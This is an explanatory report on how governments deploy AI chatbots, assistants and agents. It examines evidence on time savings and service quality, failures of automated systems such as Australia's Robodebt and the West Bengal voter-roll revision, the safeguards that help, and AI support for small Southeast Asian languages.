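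Britain spent two and a half years developing and testing a chatbot before launching it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude and answers from about 80,000 pages of official guidance, according to GDS (2026), the British government's digital service. People have to sign in and choose to use it (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). This limits the early audience, and people who opt in are perhaps more likely to remember that they are talking to software.

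Britain and Singapore both base their chatbots' answers on official text, but neither relies on that alone. A chatbot can quote the guidance correctly and still pick the wrong page for someone's circumstances, and the person asking may have no way to tell, unlike the officer answering the e-mail about the ramp.

### Systems that decide cases

When software grants a benefit or refuses a licence, the agency has to be able to give reasons, and the person affected has to be able to challenge them. The tools described so far do not make such decisions, and MDDI (2026) says agencies must have human oversight of the AI they deploy.

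The boundary between helping officials and deciding for them is hard to keep. Eighteen Singapore schools are trying Mark.ly, which helps teachers mark handwritten work in English, geography and history. It remains a tool for officials as long as teachers read the scripts and decide the marks. If a tired teacher accepts forty suggested marks without checking them, the software has in practice decided those marks. An agency that requires human review also has to give people enough time to do it.

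### From answering questions to taking action

Agents make the boundary even harder to draw. MDDI (2025) defines them as AI tools that can start and carry out actions, such as sending e-mails or updating records, and warns that the risks "can have cascading consequences". An officer can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake, and other systems may then rely on the result.

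Singapore began testing agents in 2025. That August, GovTech announced that selected officers would get Google's Agentspace, which can search across their work applications and automate tasks. GovTech and two security-related agencies would also be able to run agents on Google's Gemini models in data centres with no internet connection, according to Thian, in *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI*. This lets them use a leading commercial model on sensitive data. The ministry suggested that agents could guide businesses through licences that involve several agencies, and handle paperwork for people seeking social aid.

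GovTech is developing a larger project, the AI Assistant Desk, to give all 150,000 public officers a secure digital assistant. It combines approved AI tools with rules and a registry that records who owns each agent and what it does. The Star reported in mid-2026 that some officers were testing it and that GovTech planned a wider roll-out later that year.

The rules could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and could limit how many people an agent can write to at once. These are sensible first rules because they prevent damage that is hard to undo, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

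GovTech puts these limits in a security layer that stays the same when an agency adds or replaces an AI tool. This is safer than telling the model not to delete files, because a model can misinterpret an instruction or lose track of it during a long task. The security layer can block the deletion whatever the model does. As with the swappable model, the government keeps control of the part that should not change.

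The rules above would not, for example, stop an agent that can update records from entering the wrong income for a family. The registry would show whose agent made the error, but only after someone noticed it. GovTech will need software to look for odd behaviour, because 150,000 officers may each run several agents and no team could read all the records.

In October 2026 Singapore's government was still running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A week later it released a starter kit that helps organisations test agents by checking which tools they used, what data they opened and what decisions they made (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). This is much more demanding than testing a chatbot, where an officer can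 compare the answer with the rules, because an agent can reach the right result after opening files it had no reason to see.

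## How much have public services gained from AI so far?

Officials who use AI mostly say it saves them time, and randomised trials have confirmed this for some kinds of office work. There is much less evidence that citizens now get faster or better service. This lack of evidence matters for countries like Singapore, which chose to use AI instead of building it because they expected these gains.

Evaluations can measure time saved, output or service quality. Time saved is the minutes an official no longer spends on a task. Output is the amount of work an office finishes, such as the number of grant applications it decides in a week. Service quality is what the citizen gets, including how long the answer took and whether it was right. Governments have mostly measured time saved, usually by asking their staff.

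### What Singapore reports

Pair, the general assistant for Singapore's public officers, spread quickly. In October 2024 it had 55,000 users, about half of them active, according to GovInsider. By May 2025 about 100,000 officers had used it and 50,000 did so regularly, according to a news story carried by Magzter. In November 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament that about 80% of the country's 150,000 officers had tried it.

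The latest report card from Open Government Products lists 94,559 monthly users, or 63% of all officers. The card is labelled "Q3" without a year, but the figures almost certainly cover July to September 2026, because the card's copyright date is 2026 and an earlier card used calendar quarters.

The team estimates that Pair saves 75 minutes per task and 1.51 million hours a month across the public service. That is about 16 hours a month per user, or 44 minutes per working day. To save that much, each user would need to use Pair on about 13 tasks a month. The total would equal the working hours of about 8,700 full-time staff.

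Thirteen tasks a month is easy to believe, since it is only about three a week. An average saving of 75 minutes per task is harder to believe, because most officers use Pair for search and rewriting, and few people spend 75 minutes rewriting an e-mail. A few very large jobs could explain the average, since Pair can apply one instruction to thousands of documents. For example, an officer who saves ten minutes on each of twelve tasks and fourteen hours on a thirteenth saves 16 hours in total.

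Open Government Products does not explain how it makes the estimate. The saving per task and the total saving both fell 7% from the previous quarter, which suggests that the team multiplies an estimated number of minutes by a count of tasks. If so, any error in the minutes would change the total by the same percentage. GovTech's annual report for 2024–25 put Pair's saving at 50 minutes per task. At that rate, Pair would save about 1 million hours a month on the same tasks, a third less than Open Government Products estimates.

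If the minutes saved are officers' own estimates, as such figures usually are, they show that people find the tool useful and perhaps which tasks it suits best, but they are weak evidence of how much time it saves. Officers have to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may forget to count the time spent checking the answer. Some tasks may also be ones that nobody would have done before.

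The exact amount of time saved matters little for deciding whether to keep Pair. Pair costs $10.40 a month per active user, presumably in Singapore dollars. If an officer's time costs $40 an hour, it pays for itself by saving about 16 minutes a month. The exact figure matters much more to a finance ministry that hopes to run the same services with fewer staff.

Pair's costs rose 35% in one quarter, although its users fell 4% and the number of tasks implied by the estimates did not change. New features may explain part of the rise, since Pair can now search the web and officers' shared files, and each search gives the model more text to process. If each request uses more computing, the total bill may not fall even when AI prices do.

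### Two British evaluations of the same tool

British evaluators published much more about their methods. Between October and December 2024, 20,000 government employees in twelve organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

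That average comes from a survey of 7,115 people near the end of the trial. They chose a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group, and nobody timed the work. If the people who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would have been 9 minutes. That assumption is deliberately harsh, but it shows how much the average depends on who replied. In a statement published by UK Parliament (2025), the government nevertheless called the methodology "robust".

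One of the twelve organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, ran its own evaluation of its 1,000 licences, and its conclusion sounded very different. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found small time savings on most tasks but no robust evidence that these had improved productivity. The two evaluations covered the same software in the same months, and probably some of the same people.

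The department asked staff to keep a diary for a week, and 300 of them let the evaluators use theirs. For each task, staff recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Unlike those in the larger trial, the evaluators counted the time as lost if someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. They also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it.

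| Task | Time saved, staff's estimate | Time saved after adjustment | Observed time, with / without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 96 min | 48 min | 13 / 42 min | 4.0 / 2.5 |
| Writing e-mails | 12 min | 12 min | 7.5 / 7.7 min | 4.3 / 4.0 |
| Making slides | 48 min | none | 11 / 19 min | 1.5 / 5.0 |
| Analysing data | 120 min | 36 min | 25 / 21 min | 1.5 / 2.7 |

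Staff estimated that Copilot saved them two hours on each data analysis task, but the people observed using it were slower and less accurate than those without it. Eleven people are far too few to establish the size of the effect, and some may have been better at Excel than others.

Staff estimated that they saved an average of about 63 minutes per task, weighted by how often each kind of task appeared in the diaries. The adjusted average is about 27 minutes. Across the 300 people, the adjusted savings come to two hours a week each, or about 24 minutes a day, close to the 26 minutes in the larger trial. The time savings in the two evaluations therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

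The two evaluations differ mainly in what they counted as a gain. The larger trial's evaluators treated staff reports of saving time and feeling more productive as the result. The department's evaluators wanted to know whether the saved time had led to anything. Six colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it, and some users said they spent the time on training or a lunchtime walk. But the evaluators also wrote that testing for productivity was not a key aim and that they had collected little data on it, so they did not show that productivity stayed flat.

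If Singapore's estimates for Pair shrank in the same proportion as the department's did after its adjustment, the saving per task would fall from 75 minutes to about 32, and each user would save about 7 hours a month (around 19 minutes a working day) instead of 16. This is only a guess at the scale of the error, because Pair is a different tool with different users. Even 7 hours a month would be worth far more than Pair costs.

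A third British trial had a comparison group, though not a random one. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Copilot to 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users and adjusted statistically for differences between them. Users saved an average of 19 minutes a day, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026), and 73% said their work had improved. Most users had central office jobs, so the trial provides little evidence about staff who deal with claimants. The department also had no measurements from before the trial, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*.

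*AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that European Central Bank economists reached a higher figure for workers in general, three hours a week or about 36 minutes a day. All these numbers rest mainly on what workers say, and workers everywhere may overestimate in the same way, so the rough agreement between the numbers is weaker support than it looks.

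### What randomised trials add

Volunteers for an AI trial are often keener on the technology than their colleagues, and possibly better at using it. Researchers can avoid this bias by deciding at random who gets the tool. Two central banks have done this with their own staff.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 143 central bank employees in Ireland. Everyone first did a short exercise without AI. A randomly chosen group then got an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and graders scored the work without knowing who had used it.

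Staff with AI took 33 minutes on average to answer questions about insurance companies' reports, against 50 for staff without it, and their answers scored 17% higher. The gain in quality was nearer 12% once the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and other differences. Weaker performers benefited most. The AI assistant worked well when the answer was in one part of a report, and badly when staff had to piece it together from several.

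The other staff analysed a large set of insurance data, and AI made their results worse. Those who used it scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for those using ordinary spreadsheets, and were no faster. Current models are much better at data analysis than GPT-4o was, so a repeat of the trial might well give a different result. The British trials also used 2024 software. An agency should still test its own tasks separately, because an average of the two Irish results would have hidden both the gain and the loss.

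In the other trial, run by the National Bank of Slovakia, Marsal and Perkowski (2025, *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*) gave a random group of the bank's employees access to AI for tasks that resembled their work. Most participants did better and faster work. AI was more useful for non-routine tasks than for routine ones, yet people in routine jobs improved the most. The researchers therefore simulated what would happen if the bank changed who did which tasks, and estimated that it could produce 7.3% more. The bank has not gained that output, because it would first have to reorganise its work, as American factories did before they got much out of electric motors.

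Productivity gains from AI tend to shrink as experiments move closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in real workplaces. Gains were generally even lower in natural experiments, in which researchers study a change that an employer made for its own reasons. More than 70% of the experiments involved simple, well-defined tasks. Much government work is neither simple nor well defined, so ministries will probably see smaller gains than those in the controlled trials.

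### Does saved time become more work done?

AI raises an office's output only if someone decides how to use the time it saves. An official could answer more enquiries, check each one more carefully or go home on time. All of these may be good uses, but only answering more enquiries would increase the office's output.

A large survey suggests that few managers have made that decision. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, interviewed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025 but did not publish the results until November 2026. Among those who used AI, 79% said it had made them more productive, but only 29% said their employer now expected more of them. The share who said this about their employer was below 20% in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and more than half in South Africa.

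The researchers worry that rising demands will use up the time workers save. That is a fair concern for workers, but asking them to do somewhat more is also the most direct way to turn saved time into output. Employers can hardly plan for this when they don't know which AI tools their staff use. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. These percentages are rough because the researchers recruited paid volunteers online and did not weight the answers to match each country's public sector.

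Private companies have the same difficulty, although they can check against sales figures. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization*, a review covering seven countries, finds that workers report saving a few per cent of their hours but that measured output, earnings and employment have not risen to match. A 2026 column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, finds that firms consistently report larger gains than their revenue and staffing imply. The implied gain was about 0.6% in 2025, and firms expected about 1.8% in 2026.

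Singapore's best evidence on output comes from the social ministry's call centres. GovInsider reported in 2024 that agents there could take 40% more calls after AI took over some of their work. According to GovTech's annual report, automatic transcription cut the time agents spend writing up each case by 72%, or about 99 seconds a call. The two figures are consistent if a call and its paperwork used to take just under six minutes in total, which seems plausible.

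The total gain is modest, however. Saving 99 seconds on each of the 15,000 calls that AI summarised every month would free about 410 hours a month, or the work of two or three full-time staff. GovTech did not publish a comparison with call centres without the tool, so some of the rise may have other causes. Still, a count of calls is better evidence than an estimate of minutes, because managers can check it against the phone records.

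### Does more work mean better service?

More calls per agent could mean shorter queues, or it could mean that callers ring back because they didn't get what they needed. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tracked repeat contacts in its own customer service. After agents got an AI assistant, the average chat fell from 534 seconds to 508 and customers gave higher ratings, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). But the rate at which customers came back within three days stayed at 0.39, so the agents were apparently no better at solving problems. These are simple before-and-after averages from a company, though a government helpline could collect the same figures.

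Whether faster work shortens a citizen's wait depends on where the delay is. Suppose a grants office receives 100 enquiries a day and answers 98, so its backlog grows by two a day. Saving each official 26 minutes frees about 6% of the working day. If they spend all of that time on enquiries, the office answers about 104 a day and the backlog shrinks by four a day. A small saving can therefore make a large difference to a slightly overloaded office. But if an application for a wheelchair ramp waits five weeks for a surveyor to visit the house, writing the letter faster afterwards barely shortens the wait.

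None of the government trials above measured results for citizens, such as waiting times or the share of decisions that were wrong. Trials that measure such results appear to be very rare, even in 2026. The Copilot trials could hardly have measured them, because they mostly gave licences to office staff whose work reaches the public indirectly. In the ten-country survey, too, people used AI most for e-mails and documents and least for dealing with the public.

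Digital referrals by family doctors in Singapore cut the wait for specialist appointments from nearly a month to 1.81 days on average, according to a November 2026 headline on Open Government Products' *Built to experiment in government*. The headline does not mention AI, which may have played no part in the improvement. If the figure holds up, it suggests that connecting two offices' systems can do more for a patient than helping either office write faster.

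Researchers have tested the accuracy of AI answers, but mostly outside working services. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an audit in which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, put tens of thousands of public-service questions to leading models. Some of the answers were inconsistent or wrong, and the models repeatedly failed to flag gaps in their knowledge. Before deciding what to do about this, an agency would also need to know how often its own helpline gets the same questions wrong, because a 5% error rate, for example, could be an improvement or a serious step backwards.

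There is even less evidence on AI agents. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on standard tests for agents, looking for tests that used realistic public-sector work, followed a whole process and reported cost and fairness as well as success. No test met all the criteria. A benefits agency can therefore learn little from a high score on one of them about whether an agent would treat its claimants equally.

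Better evidence would not be expensive. Few agencies can switch everyone to a new tool on the same day, so a government could choose at random which offices go first and compare them with those that don't have the tool yet. It would need to compare how long citizens wait, how often they have to make contact again and how many decisions are overturned on appeal. Most agencies already hold these records. Singapore is especially well placed to run such a trial because GovTech supplies the same tools to many agencies and could control when each one gets them.

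## What goes wrong when governments rely on AI, and what safeguards help?

An error in software that checks eligibility can deprive a citizen of a pension or a vote, whereas a poor summary from an AI assistant wastes a few minutes of an official's time. The trials of office assistants did not cover eligibility errors, so the best evidence comes from large systems that failed, including the well-documented cases of Australia's Robodebt scheme and the 2026 voter roll in the Indian state of West Bengal.

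### Robodebt

Robodebt was a simple automated rule that involved no machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services built it to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's banking regulator. The system compared the income people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave annual totals, so the system divided each total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

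Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing in the other 13. The worker claims benefits only while unemployed and correctly reports no income. The system would spread the annual total of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the worker would seem to have hidden income while claiming. If the benefit were A$500 a fortnight and stopped at A$1,000 of earnings, the system would bill the worker for A$6,500 that they did not owe.

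The calculation works for someone who earns the same amount all year. An expert witness noted in The Conversation that many people on benefits have uneven earnings, especially students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, The New Daily (2023) reports. The Federal Court ruled the debt scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020.

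In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

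### The West Bengal voter roll

The Election Commission of India began an unusually thorough revision of voter lists in July 2025. In West Bengal, it checked voters against the 2002 list, which was on paper and mostly in Bengali. One program converted the old names into English, and another searched them for each voter or an older relative. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom, examined the commission's internal data, interviewed officials and found that the software was untested.

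On 27 December the commission began summoning voters whom the software could not find on the old list. Two days later the state election office told its district officials that the converted list contained errors. Officials could then excuse people whose names they found on the paper copy.

The commission nevertheless used the same software to search more widely for "logical discrepancies" among voters it had already matched, such as a name with two spellings, six or more voters linked to one ancestor, or an implausible age gap between parent and child. It flagged 13.1 million people, about 17% of the state's voters. Many members of the Oraon community, for example, spell their surname "Xalxo", but the software turned the Bengali spelling into "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch.

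*India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (Mohan, 2026) describes the software as AI-based. That description probably fits the conversion of names, which computers now usually do with machine learning, better than the checks on ages and family size, which followed fixed rules. Another investigation by The Reporters' Collective reported that the commission ran the system without written instructions or manuals, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it used AI.

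The commission had reason to look for errors. It told the Supreme Court that two people on the roll appeared to have more than 200 children each, according to CDJ Legal News' *West Bengal SIR shows 'logical discrepancies' that defy scientific possibilities* (2026). The Siasat Daily's *ECI explains why 'logical discrepancy' cases are high* reports that state election officials said fake voters had linked themselves to real voters' families. Such records deserve investigation, but the commission sent the same summons to people whose names had two spellings.

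Officials adjudicated about 6 million cases. They found more than half of these people, 3.2 million, eligible to vote and left 2.7 million off the roll. Faridul Islam, a fashion designer in Kolkata who had voted 15 times before, was still missing because the list had his name as "Fa. Ridul". The commission closed the list on 11 April, twelve days before voting began and before most of those affected could appeal.

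Local officials, voters and journalists had noticed the errors by then. Sabar Institute, a research organisation in Kolkata, analysed the deletions and found that the new checks disproportionately affected Muslims, women and other marginalised groups. In February the Supreme Court criticised the checks as "not based on ground realities", but it did not reverse the deletions.

### Why the errors lasted

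Both governments could have stopped much earlier. Robodebt continued for three years after heavy public criticism in 2016, and West Bengal's officials knew about the faulty conversion within two days of the first summonses.

Neither government had each decision checked by someone with time to think about it. Robodebt raised debts solely from averaged income. In West Bengal, the commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" because officers signed each one after considering it. But two of these officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over eight hours, they had less than half a minute for each. Staff also feared blame for letting someone through. One said he sent a notice even when the difference was a single syllable because he would "not risk it."

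Citizens then had to prove the software wrong. Robodebt notices could concern earnings from years earlier, so people needed old payslips. In West Bengal, domestic workers and farm labourers missed paid work to collect photocopies and visit government offices. In Haryana, another Indian state, a pensioner whom officials had recorded as dead visited the district offices in person but could not get the record changed. His family went about ten times, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Officials restored the pension only after he staged a mock wedding procession and met a local politician.

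Appeals came too late or changed too little. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A person who appealed could escape a debt while the department used the same faulty method to bill thousands of others.

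West Bengal's tribunals could not keep up with the appeals. By 7 August they had decided about 83,000 of 3.8 million, and 91% of those decisions favoured including the voter, according to Chatterjee in *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far*. The total also covers 1.6 million appeals against names that the commission had kept, according to Jain (2026) in *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*, so the figure doesn't mean that 91% of deletions were wrong. At the pace of those first months, clearing the backlog would take more than fifteen years. In November, with about 2.2 million appeals still waiting, the Supreme Court ordered the commission to add tribunals and give priority to deleted voters, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Directs EC To Increase Tribunals, Prioritise Voter Deletion Appeals*.

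Poor records made all of this worse. Annual tax totals are good enough for tax, but they cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The clerks who compiled a voter list in 2002 had no reason to expect that a misspelling would matter 24 years later. Telangana, also in India, combined data from several sources to decide who qualified for welfare, and its system reportedly recorded people as owning assets they did not have (Amnesty International, 2024). One family lost subsidised food because of a car it didn't own, according to the Pulitzer Center. A Telangana official replied that in-person checks had been opaque and corrupt. That may well be true, but poor families find it no easier to challenge a wrong database entry than a corrupt official.

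### What helps

**Testing before release** is probably the cheapest safeguard. Japan's Children and Families Agency spent ¥1 billion (about US$6.7 million) on an AI system to detect child abuse, then cancelled it after a 62% failure rate in tests, according to Unseen Japan's *Japan Cancels Billion-Yen AI Child Abuse Detection System After Failed Tests*. The agency lost the money but found the fault before relying on the system to protect children. Robodebt would have failed a similar test on a few hundred old cases with known payslips.

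A test needs to cover the whole process. Rystrøm and colleagues note that studies of earlier failures, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, often attribute them to too much focus on the decision and too little on the steps before and after it. In West Bengal, the problems began when software converted the names, before it had assessed anyone.

**Human review** works if the reviewer has time, relevant knowledge and permission to disagree. Officials reinstated 3.2 million voters, which is strong evidence that examining individual cases catches errors. A booth officer in Kolkata said half the people summoned in his area would not have needed a hearing if he could have reviewed the list first.

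But a reviewer can defer to the AI. In 2023 the authorities in Mie, Japan, acknowledged that an AI score had influenced a decision not to take a child into protective custody. The child later died. Fox News reports that the governor said the scores were "only for reference", but an official who sees a reassuring score may find it hard to ignore. One remedy is to have officials record their own view before they see the score.

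Review also takes a great deal of staff time. If the officers in charge of West Bengal's 294 constituencies had spent ten minutes on each of the 13.1 million flagged voters, each officer would have needed about 930 working days. An agency should therefore work out how many cases its staff can examine and set the software to flag no more than that, starting with the most serious, such as the West Bengal voters listed as having 200 children.

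Generative AI makes this kind of checking necessary for ordinary documents too. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. Looking up each reference would have caught the nonexistent studies.

An appeal protects people much better if they keep their benefit or their right to vote while they wait for a decision. Some people will keep money they should not have, but the agency can recover it later, whereas a person wrongly kept from voting cannot vote after the election. Agencies should also have to review a rule when they keep losing appeals over it. The department that ran Robodebt in Australia had no such duty, although tribunals identified the scheme's fault years before the Federal Court did.

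The evidence for public registers and audits is weaker. A register, which lists the systems a government uses and their purposes, would have saved journalists some of the work of piecing together information about West Bengal's software from leaks and interviews. But Robodebt continued through several inquiries by oversight bodies, and neither case shows that publicity alone stops a bad system. An auditor probably needs the power to suspend a system and enough independence to do so when the government wants to keep it.

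### The rules in Southeast Asia

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026, binds government agencies as well as companies, except for work exclusively on defence, security or cryptography. It puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously damage people's lives, health or rights.

| Safeguard | What Vietnam's law requires | Weakness |
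|---|---|---|
| Testing | An assessment before a high-risk system goes into use | Providers can assess many systems themselves |
| Human review | Decision-makers must review AI results and remain responsible | No minimum time for each case |
| Redress | Whoever operates a high-risk system must normally compensate people it harms, even if it followed the rules | The article on state use creates no right to appeal a decision |
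| Public information | A national database, and published impact reports from agencies with high-risk systems | Reports leave out state and trade secrets |
| Audit | Regular inspections, with access to logs and training data | State bodies inspect other state bodies |

The compensation rule is the most promising part because it gives an agency a financial reason to test a system properly. The duty to review results is less reassuring, because India's election commission also said that its officers considered every notice.

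According to Baker McKenzie (2026), most systems that were already running have until March 2027 to comply with the law, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027. The government still has to settle many of the law's details.

Robodebt might also fall outside a law like this. Vietnam defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers its outputs from data, and it is debatable whether dividing by 26 counts as inference. A duty to check and explain would protect more people if it covered every automated decision about a citizen.

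Singapore relies more on guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and to make particular people accountable for it. The framework is voluntary, but officials must follow internal government rules on data and human oversight, and GovTech is building technical limits into its agents. The government can change these rules and limits quickly as the technology changes, but citizens have to trust it to enforce them on itself.

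Singapore's AI Safety Institute is working with its Korean counterpart on AgentID, a tool for identifying and managing AI agents, according to BIIA. Malaysia has set up its own safety institute, and Thailand's AI Governance Practice Center offers training, risk testing and written guides. This work can help agencies that want to be careful, but guides cannot force an agency to be careful.

Indonesia shows why binding rules matter. In *Indonesia's largest AI experiment barely has safety net*, Halim (2026) warns that officials are using AI to "clean" the personal data of 270 million people across eight ministries. Accurate records could prevent mistakes like those in Telangana, but cleaning them involves the same kind of large-scale matching that went wrong in West Bengal. Wrongly changing one record in a thousand would affect 270,000 people.

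### Governments with few specialists

Safeguards need people who can test software, read audit logs and hear appeals, and many poorer countries have few such people. UNDP (2025), the United Nations development agency, found few documented examples of government AI in Asia and the Pacific with evidence over time, and most came from rich countries such as Singapore and South Korea. There is therefore little evidence on whether Singapore's results would carry over to Laos or Cambodia.

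Bhutan, a South Asian country with fewer than a million people, is building a national AI platform connected to a shared store of government data. The first phase will use models from outside providers, and a later move to computers inside the country depends on funding, according to *South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (Shareef, 2026). Shareef, a former Maldivian minister of state, points out that a government can have the legal power to regulate AI and still be unable to inspect the systems it buys.

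In May 2026 the Maldives asked the public to help choose which government AI projects to build first. Five institutions proposed 23 uses, and an online vote counted for 30% of the score, alongside an expert jury and a live audience. The vote was an inexpensive way to find out what people wanted, but it could only change the order of the projects. Shareef found no published final results and no account of which systems had gone into service. The president announced an AI bill in April, but it was not on parliament's public list in early December.

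Countries without the staff to enforce a long AI law may do better with narrow rules. Nepal's Supreme Court has endorsed a policy that lets AI assist the courts but leaves judges to write the judgments. Any court can understand that rule and check whether judges follow it. A small welfare office could adopt an equally short rule requiring an official to speak to recipients before their payments stop.

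Small populations also make human review practical. If software flagged one in fifty of the Maldives' roughly 500,000 people, officials would have 10,000 cases to check. At ten minutes each, the checks would take one person about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of work.

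## How do smaller countries get AI that works in their own languages?

The strongest AI models work best in English, so a government that serves people in Khmer, Lao or Burmese gets weaker answers and often pays more for each one. It can train an open-weight model further on local text, as Singapore does, or build a model from scratch, as Malaysia has. It can also wait, because general models are improving quickly in small languages.

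### Why small languages get worse and dearer AI

A model learns a language from the text its developer collects, much of it from the web. About 17 million people speak Khmer. The language accounts for about 0.009% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training, compared with about 41% for English, according to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). The software that sorts the pages by language probably misses some Khmer, but even ten times as much would be less than 0.1% of the archive.

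Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and AI judges compared the results with the originals. Translation quality closely followed a language's share of the web. Scores fell from around 0.85 out of 1 for the best-supported European languages to below 0.35 for the languages with the least text, although newer models are narrowing the gap.

The researchers also asked models to spot grammatical mistakes. One sample sentence, meaning "I bought two sets of clothes", used a Khmer counting word that does not go with clothes, and four of five models missed the mistake. On the full set of Khmer sentences, nearly all the models did no better than guessing. Linguists had picked these sentences because they fooled AI, so the result does not mean that half of a chatbot's everyday Khmer is wrong. But an office should not rely on a model to proofread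 its official letters.

Khmer also costs more to process. Software called a tokeniser first cuts text into pieces called tokens, and providers charge by the token. The tokeniser uses a fixed list of pieces that were common in the developer's data, so an ordinary English word is usually one token, but a Khmer word is often many, some of them smaller than a single letter.

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared how many tokens the same news text, nearly 2,000 sentences long, takes in different languages with the tokenisers of widely used models. Khmer took 3.24 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's tokeniser, 6.27 times with the one for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 14.32 times with Mistral's. Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest ratio, at 2.43. If an agency pays $100 to process a set of documents in English, the same documents in Khmer would cost $627 with Qwen3's tokeniser at the same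 price per token. Models can also handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so a case file that fits in English may be too long in Khmer.

Falling prices make the surcharge less serious. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, a sixfold surcharge puts a Khmer-speaking office about nine months behind an English-speaking one. Most ministries could accept that delay. Poor answers are a bigger problem, because lower prices don't make answers about matters such as pensions more accurate.

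### How Singapore adapts foreign models

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of open models from AI Singapore, a national research programme. It shares S$70 million of public funding with a sister model, MERaLiON (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). Tan, a senior minister of state, said SEA-LION was not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards.

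AI Singapore trained the first version of its SEA-LION language models from scratch, then switched to adapting other developers' models. It evaluates them with a standard set of tests called SEA-HELM.

| Version | Base models | SEA-HELM result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 (2023) | None; 3 and 7 billion parameters | — |
| v2 (2024) | Meta's Llama 3 | — |
| v3 (2024) | Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 | 63.2 across five languages (Gemma version) |
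| v4 (2025) | Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, Switzerland's Apertus | Gemma version fourth of 55 models; Qwen version first among open models under 200 billion parameters |
| v4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 | — |
| v4.8 (September 2026) | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | 63.4 across seven languages (larger version) |
| v5 (November 2026) | Qwen, Nemotron | — |

The v3 score comes from *SEA-HELM* (2025). The v4 rankings come from Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* and Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025), and both companies have an interest in the rankings. The v5 entry comes from a third-party catalogue, LLM Reference's *AI Singapore*. AI Singapore added Malay, Burmese and new kinds of question to the benchmark between the scores of 63.2 and 63.4, so the similar scores do not show that SEA-LION failed to improve.

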